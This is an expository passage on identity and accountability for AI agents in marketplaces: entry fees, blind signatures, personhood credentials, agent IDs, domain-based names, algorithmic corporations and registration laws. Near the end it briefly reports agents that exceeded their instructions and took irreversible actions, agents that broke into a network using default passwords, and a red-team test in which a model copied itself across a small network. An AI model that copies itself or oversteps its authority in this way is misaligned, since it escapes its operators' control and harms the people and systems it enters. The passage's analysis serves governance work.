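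The number of markets matters more than the number of decisions, because agents in the same market influence each other. Wibral's eight sessions per condition left real doubt about a fairly large difference. With language models, a hundred markets per condition should be affordable, and researchers could repeat the test whenever a new model appears. Repeating it would be worthwhile because every language model in CoopEval and ALIGN dates from 2025 or earlier, and older and newer models already differed greatly.

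## Identifiers that make a fresh start costly

In most of the calculations so far, a cheat could take a new identifier for free. The most direct way to change that is to charge an entry fee for each one.

With the usual payoffs and a turnover rate of α = 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average, and honest trade is worth 10 over a whole stay. A player who cheats gains 1. With probability 0.9 he is still there in the next round and has to buy a new name for a fee F. The fee deters him if 0.9F ≥ 1, so about 1.11 is enough. Other players can then trust newcomers at once instead of demanding dues.

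Friedman and Resnick see two advantages in fees. A fee only moves money from one party to another, whereas a long registration process wastes everybody's time and dues waste some of the gains from trade. Unlike a stake, a fee also doesn't require anyone to decide who has misbehaved.

They first consider sharing the fees equally among the existing players. Honest players, who use only one name, would on average get the whole fee back. But players might stay just to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon would not recover what they paid. Giving the fees to charity or to the marketplace's owner avoids these problems, but some people then no longer find it worthwhile to join.

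In Friedman and Resnick's example, α is 0.1 and there are two kinds of player. The poor feel a fee of F as a loss of F, while the rich feel it as a loss of F/100. Honest trade is worth 10, so the poor will pay at most 10 to join. The rich will cheat and return under a new name unless 0.9 × F/100 ≥ 1, which requires a fee of about 111. No single fee is therefore low enough for the poor to join and high enough to deter the rich from cheating.

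A fee of 2 would admit everyone and keep the poor honest, but the rich would cheat in every round. If a fifth of the players are rich, an honest player averages 0.6 per round and a rich one 1.6. A fee of 111 would stop the cheating but exclude the poor, who make up the other four-fifths.

Wealth matters in this example because the players don't cheat for money. The woman who invented illnesses in online support groups, for instance, wanted sympathy. AI operators who cheat usually do so for money, and an operator rich enough to barely notice a $100 fee should also barely notice the proceeds of a $100 theft. The problem returns when some agents handle much larger jobs than others. If one agent could steal $100 at a time and another earns $1 per job, deterring the first requires a fee of $111, but the second can pay at most $10. A marketplace can't see how rich its members are, but it can see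 the size of their jobs, so it could sell a cheaper identifier that is valid only for small jobs.

### One identifier for each person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a system that works on rich and poor alike. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each arena, such as a marketplace or a group of forums. People can still join under ordinary names, but the other members distrust anyone who does. A newcomer who uses the once-in-a-lifetime identifier is therefore committing not to come back under another one, so members can trust them.

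If the intermediary knew which identifier belonged to whom, it could expose everyone. A technique called a blind signature prevents this. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A new member writes the identifier she wants on a letter, and seals the letter in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
2. She signs the outside with her real name and sends the envelope to the intermediary.
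3. The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she has not already had an identifier for this arena.
4. The intermediary signs the outside without opening the envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the letter.
5. She takes out the letter and shows it to the other members.

The intermediary knows that she has an identifier, and the other members know that the identifier is genuine, but none of them can link it to her.

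On a computer, multiplication does the work of the envelope. In one common version, the intermediary publishes two numbers, say 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3 and taking the remainder again, which should give back the original number. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret one.)

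Suppose the member's identifier is 8. She picks a random number, 10, multiplies 8 by 10³ to get 8,000, and sends the intermediary the remainder after division by 33, which is 14. The intermediary signs 14 and returns 20. Signing turns the factor 10³ into 10, so she divides 20 by 10 and gets 2, which is a valid signature on her identifier because 2³ = 8. The intermediary has seen only 14 and 20.

The intermediary could still guess who owns an identifier by watching which one appears just after a request. Members can prevent this by waiting a random time before using theirs. Each arena can also have only one intermediary, unless competitors share their lists of who has already enrolled. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the job under a contract that fixes the price, and auditing the winner to check that it issues each person only one identifier.

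The size of an arena determines how far a bad record follows its owner. If each forum is a separate arena, a banned hoaxer can start again in the next one. Treating the whole internet as one arena prevents this, but it also puts a person's comments in an Alcoholics Anonymous group under the same name as everything else they do online.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system for an internet full of AI that can pass for human. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove they are a real person without revealing anything else. Each issuer gives each person at most one. Services and issuers can't use the credential to link the holder's activity across sites, even if they work together.

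To enrol for a credential, a person has to provide evidence that an AI system can't produce, for example by appearing in person or presenting a passport. The issuer also checks that the person has not enrolled before. Later, the holder's device can send a website a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has yet used that credential there. Each holder has one lasting pseudonym per website and a different one elsewhere, so a website can ban a person without identifying them.

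Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution controls who counts as a person, but this weakens the limit on fresh starts. On a marketplace that accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts, cheat under four of them and still have one left. That is still far better than an unlimited supply of accounts, and the marketplace could accept fewer issuers if the frauds were large. Issuers also have to renew credentials periodically to limit theft and resale. If a renewed credential came with a new pseudonym, every renewal would allow another fresh start.

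A cheat could also pay someone else for the use of a credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever credentials have no usage limit, with people passing the check and then handing their accounts to bots. People already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for a fraction of a cent each. If each credential allows only one account per website, its holder can sell only one account on each site, so the price should be higher. A cheat who buys a new name this way profits whenever cheating brings in more than that price.

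### A thousand agents behind one person

Adler and colleagues also suggest that people attach their credentials to their AI agents. A service would then know that a real person is behind an agent, and could suspend that person for ignoring harm the agent does. The credential could also show that several agents have the same owner. In one of their examples, a buyer at an auction site sends several agents with very low offers to convince the seller that an item is worth little. The seller would not be fooled if the credentials showed that all the offers came from one person.

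Suppose one person runs a thousand translation agents. A marketplace that allowed three accounts per person would stop him from posing as a crowd of reviewers, but it would also prevent an honest operator from giving each of its agents an account. The marketplace could instead accept all thousand and show that the same person runs them. If any of them broke an agreement, he would lose trade across the whole group, as if they shared one name.

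But buyers can't use his credential to tell the agents apart. As with the pooled records described earlier, a few agents with careless instructions would barely change the overall breach rate, so a buyer who hires one of them gets no warning. If the marketplace suspends the credential, it also stops all the good agents.

Personhood credentials also work poorly for firms, because a company is not a person. If employees used their own credentials for company agents, a firm with a thousand staff could appear to be a thousand unrelated people, and an employee who left would take her agents' record with her. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that a victim who wants compensation still doesn't know whom to sue. Official registration of operators could help with both problems.

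### Identifiers for the agents themselves

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session. Each ID has a unique string and can link to information such as the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that plane's maintenance history.

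They also consider what should happen to an ID when an agent changes. An instance that a user saves and reloads would keep its ID. If a user returns to an earlier point in a conversation and continues it in two directions, each branch would get its own ID, linked to the original. A fine-tuned system, one that someone has trained further, would get a new system number linked to the old one.

These links help investigators. In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different AI companies to place them. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit, since the police could probably get the same answer more slowly from IP addresses.

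The links do much less to prevent whitewashing. A user who presses "new chat" gets a new ID for free, and can paste in the old conversation without creating a link. The company running the model could look for such copies by comparing the inputs of each user's instances, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. People who run models on their own computers have no such company to issue IDs. For them, the 2024 proposal points to Let's Encrypt, an automated service that gives websites free security certificates. A similar free service for agents would keep new names as cheap as they are now.

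An instance ID therefore shows which of the thousand agents delivered the filler, but the operator loses nothing by replacing that agent. To deter the operator, the marketplace also has to know which agents belong to that operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying an agent and linking it to an operator as separate tasks. "Identity binding" links an agent to a person or firm, "certification" backs claims about the agent's properties, and the agent's ID can present both. The link to a person need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only after harm occurs.

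### Names built on web domains

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a set of draft standards that ties an agent's identity to a web domain such as example.com. In the first version, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority would have verified the legal entity behind each agent. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, require only proof of control over a domain and make legal identity optional. The process works like this:

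1. The operator sends the registration authority a domain name, a version number, the address where others can reach the agent, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority asks the operator to publish a particular code on the domain, which only someone who controls it can do.
3. The authority issues a certificate that ties this version of the agent to the domain.
4. It enters the registration in a public log, where anyone can detect a later change or deletion.
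5. The operator adds records to the domain that tell others where to check the registration.

Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. The domain stays the same, so its ratings survive an update, and clients can see which ratings predate the current version. If a different operator takes over the domain, the authority has to revoke the old registration. This is better for clients than ERC-8004, which lets an account change hands unnoticed. Someone who bought the company or its passwords could presumably still take over without triggering the rule.

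The log records the version an operator declared, which may not be the one running. An operator could pass a safety audit and then swap the model without registering the change. Courtney and colleagues mention secure hardware and cryptographic proofs as future ways to verify which version is running.

The cost of a fresh start under ANS depends on whether buyers rate each agent's full name or the whole domain. The owner of example.com can create any number of names, such as agent1.example.com and agent2.example.com, without buying another domain. If buyers rate each full name separately, the owner can replace a badly rated name for free. If they combine all the ratings under example.com, the owner has to buy a new domain to start again, which might cost about $10. But then all the customers of a platform that hosts agents under its own domain would share one reputation.

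An operator can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for an organisation, so that ratings follow the organisation from one domain to another. A cheat would leave the code out, so it deters cheating only if buyers distrust agents without one.

Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* reported in June 2026 that the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, would launch ANS as an open standard. A co-author of version 2 works at GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, which might benefit if every agent operator needed a domain. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as drafts.

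### Identifiers without a registrar

The Linux Foundation's version also supports decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, a web standard for names that people and programs can create without a central registrar. A DID leads to a short document that lists the holder's public keys. With many kinds of DID, the holder can replace a lost or ageing key and keep the name. This would help an honest agent take its record from one marketplace to another. Courtney and colleagues suggest using DIDs to preserve reputations across software versions.

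Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) let an agent keep a good reputation, but they don't prevent it from abandoning an identifier with a bad one. Many kinds of DID are free, so anyone can create a thousand. Replacing a DID built on a domain name or a blockchain account costs about as much as replacing the domain or account.

At its San Francisco meeting in late 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force was still working out what agent identifiers are for. Flanagan points out that a service may need to know only what an agent is permitted to do. For example, a hotel can accept a booking from an agent that proves it is authorised to spend $300, without learning who authorised it.

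A related proposal concerns records of who delegated what to whom. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) asked for a session on keeping agents accountable when they act for users across several services. The Task Force declined the request in July 2026, but Flanagan lists a session on the subject at the later meeting. Records of delegation could help the victims of a sub-agent that no longer exists by letting them trace the order back to whoever gave it.

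| Identifier | What is it bound to? | What does a new one cost? | Does history follow a change? | Who can revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | Whoever holds the login | The entry fee | Yes, even when the software or owner has changed | The marketplace |
| Once-in-a-lifetime identifier | One person in one arena | The use of someone else's identity | Yes, whatever software the person runs | Members can shun it |
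| Personhood credential | One person per issuer | Enrolling with another issuer, or paying for someone else's credential | Within one website, but not between websites | Websites can suspend it, and the issuer can refuse to renew it |
| Instance ID | Roughly one chat session | Nothing | Only if the company running the model links the new ID to the old one | The company can shut the instance down |
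| ANS name | A domain and a software version | Nothing for a subdomain, or the price of a new domain | Across versions, but not after a change of operator | The registration authority |
| DID | Usually a cryptographic key | Often nothing | As long as the holder keeps the DID | Usually only the holder |

Only the two identifiers bound to a person make a fresh start hard for a wealthy operator, and neither distinguishes between that person's agents. A marketplace could combine them with instance IDs, so that buyers see which agent failed and the record stays attached to the operator.

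### Proving identity and proving good conduct

A valid identifier shows who is speaking but doesn't show that the speaker is honest. Courtney and colleagues describe a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. A fraudster registers a domain resembling the supplier's and gets a genuine security certificate for it, because the certificate proves only that he controls the domain. He could presumably register a fake agent with ANS too. To catch the fraud, the payment agent would still have to compare the domain with the supplier's real one, or notice that the fake agent has no history.

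Agent Name Service (ANS) has three levels of verification, Bronze, Silver and Gold, which describe how many checks the client has made and do not rate the agent. A swindler with a properly registered domain could pass all the checks. Courtney and colleagues leave audits and records of past conduct to other organisations. Similarly, according to the ANS website, developers' own applications must decide what an agent may do.

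Outside certifiers may not do this job well. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, who found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

For example, suppose that 10% of agents are dishonest and a certifier approves anyone who pays. Every dishonest agent buys a certificate, because it needs help to win trust, but only half of the honest ones do. About 18% of certified agents are then dishonest, compared with none of the uncertified ones. Buyers who relied on the certificate would do worse than buyers who ignored it.

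A marketplace that displayed "verified" beside an agent's name could likewise lead buyers to trust it more than its record deserves.

### What lasting names cost

People may reveal more through an AI agent than by browsing. Flanagan compares someone who visits a few airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If her agent uses the same identifier everywhere, several companies could combine what they know about her. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that lasting identifiers also give advertisers and governments a way to single out agents and try to influence them.

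A separate pseudonym for each website protects her from most of this, but it also protects a cheat who moves between websites. No arrangement avoids this trade-off completely. The damage is smallest if each arena covers the activities where the same misconduct matters, such as all translation marketplaces, and nothing else.

Lasting names can also exclude people. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on government papers would shut many of them out at first. Small operators may also struggle, because someone who runs one agent at home needs the same registrations as a company with a thousand. Under ANS, that includes a new registration for every change to the software, though the project provides tools that reduce this to one command. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended limited experiments in which agents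 without IDs could still use services.

Someone who steals an identifier can exploit its good reputation or leave its owner with a bad one. Innocent users may lack the money or expertise to prove that someone else was responsible, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Theft does more harm when the identifier is hard to replace. A victim can abandon a free pseudonym and start again, but she can replace a once-in-a-lifetime identifier only if the issuer makes an exception. If exceptions were allowed, cheats would also claim to be victims of theft, so the issuer would have to investigate every claim.

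Issuers gain power over everyone who needs an identifier. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. They suggest audits, and possibly a right to make an issuer delete a person's data. But an issuer that had deleted all of a person's data couldn't stop that person from enrolling again, so people could use this right to escape a bad record. ANS has a similar weakness, because one company may run both the registration authority and the log, and could forge log entries. Courtney and colleagues propose regularly publishing fingerprints of the log on a separate ledger so outsiders can detect later changes.

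These costs would be easier to avoid if people behaved well under untraceable names, and Brennan and Pettit's argument about esteem, described earlier, suggests that they often do. On this view, a forum doesn't need to know who its respected members are. The argument is weaker for newcomers, who have no esteem to lose yet, and for AI agents, which may not want any. It could still apply to an operator who has spent years building an agent's name and is proud of it.

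Pseudonyms may also protect people less than they used to. Researchers reported in 2026 that language models can link pseudonymous accounts that belong to the same person. If so, a person may be recognisable on two websites from what she writes, even when her credentials can't be connected. A community could use the same method to recognise a banned member who returns, which would make a fresh start harder without any credential issuer. The method would also wrongly match some people, but two people it matched could clear themselves if they both held credentials from the same issuer, since the issuer gives each person only one.

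It is unclear how well this would work on AI agents. The wording of an agent's messages depends heavily on its model, so two agents run by unrelated operators on the same model could look like one offender under two names. An operator could also disguise a banned agent by switching it to another model.

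## Registration and legal entities for AI agents

An operator can move a banned agent to a new model, account and web domain in an afternoon, but the operator can't change their own legal identity so easily. If a customer is owed a deposit they paid to a translation agent and can prove who ran it, a court can order that person to repay the deposit, even if the money is now in an account under the agent's new name.

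An offender in the earlier calculations could keep a damaged name or replace it, and would choose whichever cost less. Damages that follow the operator add to the cost of both options. Suppose victims have a probability p of tracing the operator and collecting damages D. The loss from a breach is then

pD + the smaller of (G − B) and (G − N + k).

If new names are free and everyone trusts newcomers, the second part is zero, but the operator still expects to lose pD. If cheating gains the operator 1 and half of all victims collect damages, damages of 2 are enough to deter it.

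The law can also shut out unregistered agents more completely than a marketplace can, because an agent banned from one marketplace can still trade elsewhere. A legislature can forbid banks to serve unregistered agents and tell courts not to enforce their contracts, which makes an unregistered name almost useless.

Both powers are weak when enforcement costs more than it recovers, as when a buyer would have to sue over a $20 translation. For small breaches, registration helps mainly by giving buyers a name that the seller can't easily drop.

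### What markets already register

Hadfield and Koh argue that voluntary trade depends on legal rules about property, contracts and who may act for whom, and that these rules require a way to identify people. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen in his father's village unit before he could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. A modern firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. Being open to lawsuits helps the firm, because others would hesitate to sign a contract they couldn't enforce against it.

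They consider two ways to supply something similar for AI agents. One is to require that every agent that makes contracts be registered under a human or firm that is liable for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and even strict product liability has acquired exceptions of this kind. Employers and other principals are usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. If an owner tells an agent to "go make $1 million", it is hard to say where that authority ends.

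The other way is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as corporations can. Agents would then have to hold assets that a court could seize if they lost.

Hadfield and Koh also ask whether an agent that broke one contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite research in which erasing or censoring records sometimes improves results, for example by keeping buyers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. A legal register would make erasing a record a deliberate choice instead of leaving it to the offender.

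### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues develop the corporate route in detail. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run:

1. A human forms the A-corp and discloses that she owns it. If she sells it, the sale takes effect only once a public register records it, as with land.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number and a digital certificate. An AI manager holds the private key that goes with it, and the register publishes the matching public key.
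3. The A-corp holds money, property and computing time in its own name. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
4. The manager gives other AI agents tokens with limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another might spend up to $100.
5. A bank or shop that deals with one of these agents checks its token against the register. If the agent tries to spend $150 with a $100 token, the payment fails.
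6. If something goes wrong, the victim can sue the A-corp. Investigators can trace the token back to the manager's key and the human owner.

The law would treat every act signed with the certificate as the A-corp's own. The A-corp couldn't argue that a subagent had exceeded its instructions, because the subagent would not be a separate legal entity. A court would therefore not need to decide whether multiple copies of a model are one agent or many.

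This works well for purchases and contracts, where the other party can insist on a signature, but less well for harm that needs no signature. In the router story described earlier, agents entered a defence contractor's network using default passwords. They would have had no reason to present a corporate certificate, and the proposed rule legally attributes an act to an A-corp only if one is presented. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the records of whoever sold the agents their computing time.

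Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials. Agents may lie about who they represent, buyers of illegal goods prefer anonymity, and businesses may find it convenient not to ask. The proposal would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check that they have. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. A milder version would apply only to fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

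### Whether an A-corp would behave as one agent

A-corps are also meant to solve the problem of thick identity, the separation of AI agents into lasting units with stable goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen without anyone inspecting the agents' goals. Whatever its goals, an agent needs resources, above all computing time. If those resources belong to the A-corp, the manager will be careful about whom it trusts with them.

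They illustrate this with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy controls an A-corp, and the Copenhagen copy asks for a share of control. If it had full permissions, the Copenhagen copy might spend the A-corp's money on its own trip. The Istanbul copy can instead let it research taxi prices, then extend its permissions if it proves reliable. The Copenhagen copy has reason to accept, since it can do very little without an A-corp's resources.

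Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. Arbel and colleagues then rely on selection. They argue that an A-corp whose agents pursue conflicting goals will waste its money, run out of computing time and disappear. The survivors should be those whose agents pursue consistent goals. Such an A-corp will take care to avoid damages, because paying them would leave less for those goals.

The argument depends on the manager still needing the resources when the penalty arrives. A manager whose only goal is to book one flight has no use for them afterwards, so a court fine against the A-corp three months later does not affect that goal. The argument applies much better to long-running managers with open-ended goals.

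The resources also ultimately belong to the human owner. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and wind up the company. An owner might instead let a profitable AI manager spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But a manager has less reason to protect the company's money from a court if the owner can take everything at any time.

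Selection may be slow, too. Suppose half of all new A-corps are badly organised, and that each month 10% of the badly organised ones fail, compared with 2% of the rest. If owners replace every failed A-corp with a new one, the badly organised share falls from 50% to about 33% in a year, but it never drops below 17%. Arbel and colleagues expect developers to build better managers and users to learn which models to choose, which would reduce the share of new A-corps that are badly organised. Until then, each badly organised A-corp can do harm before it fails.

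An A-corp can also survive selection by being consistently dishonest. One that defrauds its customers, hides the evidence and never loses a lawsuit would have the stable goals that the theory predicts. The law has to be enforced against such companies often enough to make honesty the better strategy.

Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties. Such a simulation can show that a model reacts to a penalty described in its instructions, but not that groups of agents would organise themselves around a company's assets over months of trading. Nobody has yet tested that by running an A-corp.

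### Leaving a company behind

If forming an A-corp is cheap, an owner can treat it as another disposable name. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that every new A-corp needs registration and capital, and that a business split into many companies is harder to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has reasons to keep everything in one company that a swindler lacks, because it has a valuable name and expects its customers to return.

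Suppose it costs $200 to form an A-corp, and an owner puts in another $1,000. The A-corp takes $5,000 in deposits for translations, pays the money out to its owner and delivers nothing. The customers win in court but can collect only the remaining $1,000. The owner is $3,800 ahead and forms another A-corp for $200. Like the entry fees described earlier, a registration fee high enough to prevent this would also keep out honest operators with little money.

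The owner can walk away because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but not their other property. Arbel and colleagues would keep this rule for A-corps. They note that courts already make exceptions. A judge can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners personally liable if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Limited liability also doesn't protect an owner who directly ordered the wrongdoing. These exceptions would cover the translation swindle, but the customers would have to think it worth bringing a second, harder case against the owner.

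Honest owners may still take too little care. Say an A-corp has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a $4,000 safety check would halve that chance. The check prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so the A-corp should make it. But if the A-corp has only $100,000 to lose, the check saves it just $500 on average. The check would pay for itself only if the A-corp had at least $800,000 in assets. Full personal liability would give a wealthy owner a reason to insist on the check, but an AI manager that considers only the A-corp's resources would still value the check at $500.

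Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that making an owner pay for harm that nobody could practically have prevented would deter nothing. The second argument seems too strong. An owner who can't prevent particular mistakes can still decide how many agents to run and which jobs to give them, and would choose more cautiously if she had to pay for the harm. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider exceptions to limited liability, or even its abolition, if experience showed a need.

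Disclosing ownership may protect better against disposable companies. If buyers can see that the owner of a new A-corp abandoned three others with unpaid debts, the new name will not hide her record. But Arbel and colleagues also say that a credential need not ordinarily reveal the owner to trading partners, much as a shop does not learn a cardholder's details from the bank. A buyer who sees only the A-corp's number would then treat a repeat offender as a newcomer.

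The register could avoid this by showing, beside each A-corp's number, how many judgments the same owner's earlier companies had left unpaid. The judge in the model of medieval trade gave merchants similar information, and showing it would not require the owner's name. An offender could still pay someone else to act as the registered owner, so the registrar would have to check who really controlled the company.

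Owners could also register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues report that the law professor Lynn LoPucki raised this possibility when he argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he expected to be useful mostly for crime. They reply that a large country could require registration for selling to its residents or buying computing time there. This depends on enforcement at those sales and purchases, so it would do little about an agent that runs on its owner's own computers and sells abroad.

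### Whether agents need to be legal persons

Courts can hold firms responsible for AI agents without giving the agents any legal status. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Law at the Speed of AI*, where they argue for registering agents to people and firms.

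They also describe a much larger case that may test the limits of this approach. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

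California could sue OpenAI, a firm able to pay damages and change how it tests its models, without having to decide how many agents took part or which of them had goals of their own. If the agents had belonged to an A-corp, the state could also have sought that company's assets, but it would presumably still have wanted to sue the developer. The case has not yet established what OpenAI did or owes.

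Arbel and colleagues would answer that many cases have no such defendant, or have one that took every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues give reason to think the second situation is less common than it might seem. They argue that in several legal systems, a person can be liable if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact course of events was not. In published incidents, agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a company that deploys an agent today can't easily claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable. It should therefore limit the agent's authority and keep the power to revoke it.

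This narrows the gap that A-corps are supposed to fill but doesn't close it. When an operator can't pay or is out of reach, victims could collect from the assets held in an A-corp. But a compulsory deposit or insurance policy could do the same without making the agent a legal person, and the amount could rise with the harm the agent might do.

Legal personhood also achieves little by itself, as Argentina's plans illustrate. Existing Argentine law requires every company to have people behind it, either directly or as representatives of another company, according to El Cronista. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents.

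*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, discusses the bill. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its assets for harm its AI agents caused. But a victim would first have to find out which company's agents were responsible, and the bill does not provide for a register of agents, digital keys or disclosure of the owners.

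In the same post, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. They agree that personhood without identification would be dangerous, but argue that agents are entering these systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would at least give the law names and assets to act on.

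Other parts of the Argentine reform could make companies easier to discard. El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* reports that an official told a Senate hearing in June that the public register would stop being a bureaucratic filter and become enabling infrastructure. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* explains that, under the bill, registers could not restrict anything that the law allows. Less paperwork would help honest founders, but it would also help an operator who wanted to set up a new company after every fraud.

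The bill was still before the Senate when iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* was published, and it may change before it becomes law. The article reports that the original text allowed AI agents to sit on boards of directors. In August, the leader of the government's bloc in the Senate announced that the bloc would seek to require accountable humans in automated companies. That change would give victims a person to pursue, but only if they could identify the right company.

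### Registers of agents

Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations as legal entities. These organisations use software on a blockchain to make collective decisions. Arbel and colleagues see the laws as a precedent for governing a company through software, but they would not copy the blockchain systems, which are often designed to keep participants anonymous.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in a public database before selling them. Blycha and colleagues point out that registration records who supplied a system but does not check what the system does afterwards. They also think most AI agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

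The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each agent as a legal object, not as a person. The entry would link the agent to an identified person or firm and to machine-readable contracts that set out what it may do. When the agent tried to do something these contracts govern, such as making a payment, software on each party's side would check the contracts, then allow the act, refuse it or pass the decision to a human.

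Blycha and colleagues want registration to happen when someone creates an agent. If an operator registers it later, the register has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. They also want an independent registrar, so that governments and trading partners need not take an AI company's word about its own agents. A government could run the register itself or approve an outside one. Either way, it would still depend on the steward of the underlying protocols for their specification and certification. The steward is currently Nooriam, the company that developed the protocols, but an independent standards body could take over.

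The register would hold agents' identities and legal status without people's names, and it need not reveal what agents have done. That protects privacy, but it means the register would mainly help a victim or court find the responsible party. Buyers who wanted to know how often that party's agents had broken agreements would need a separate record of conduct, linked to the same registration.

Blycha and colleagues compare their plan with one by Kevin Werbach, who proposes three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The standard level also records its function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use, in return for some legal protection. At the full level, the deployer posts a bond that can pay for harm, much like the stakes described earlier.

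| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What it ties an agent to | What happens without registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Proposal | A company with assets and a disclosed human owner | The agent can't hold property or make contracts, and businesses face penalties for dealing with it |
| Argentina's automated companies | Bill before the Senate | A company, and perhaps accountable humans after amendment | The original bill has no register of agents |
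| EU database | Part of the AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system | The provider may not put that system on the market, but most agents are probably exempt |
| Werbach's three levels | Proposal | A responsible deployer, with a bond at the highest level | The deployer goes without the legal protections |
| Autonomy Under Law | Proposal | A person or firm, and contracts that limit the agent's authority | Participating organisations refuse to deal with the agent |

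Refusing unregistered agents works only if most of the organisations they need also refuse them. An agent that ten marketplaces turn away can still trade on an eleventh, and every unregistered agent there makes that marketplace more attractive to others. Blycha and colleagues therefore expect the benefits of registration to grow as operators register a larger share of agents, and recommend making registration compulsory before unregistered agents become widespread.

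The hardest case is an agent that copies itself without anyone's permission. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a small network in four of five trials. The researchers had made breaking into the computers trivially easy, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would fare against real defences. But an agent that spread this way would have no responsible operator to sue and no central point at which anyone could shut it down.

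Registration could still stop such an agent from renting computers, receiving payments or selling its work to any organisation that checks credentials. But the agent could keep running on devices it had already broken into, since it would not need a contract, bank account or name to use them.
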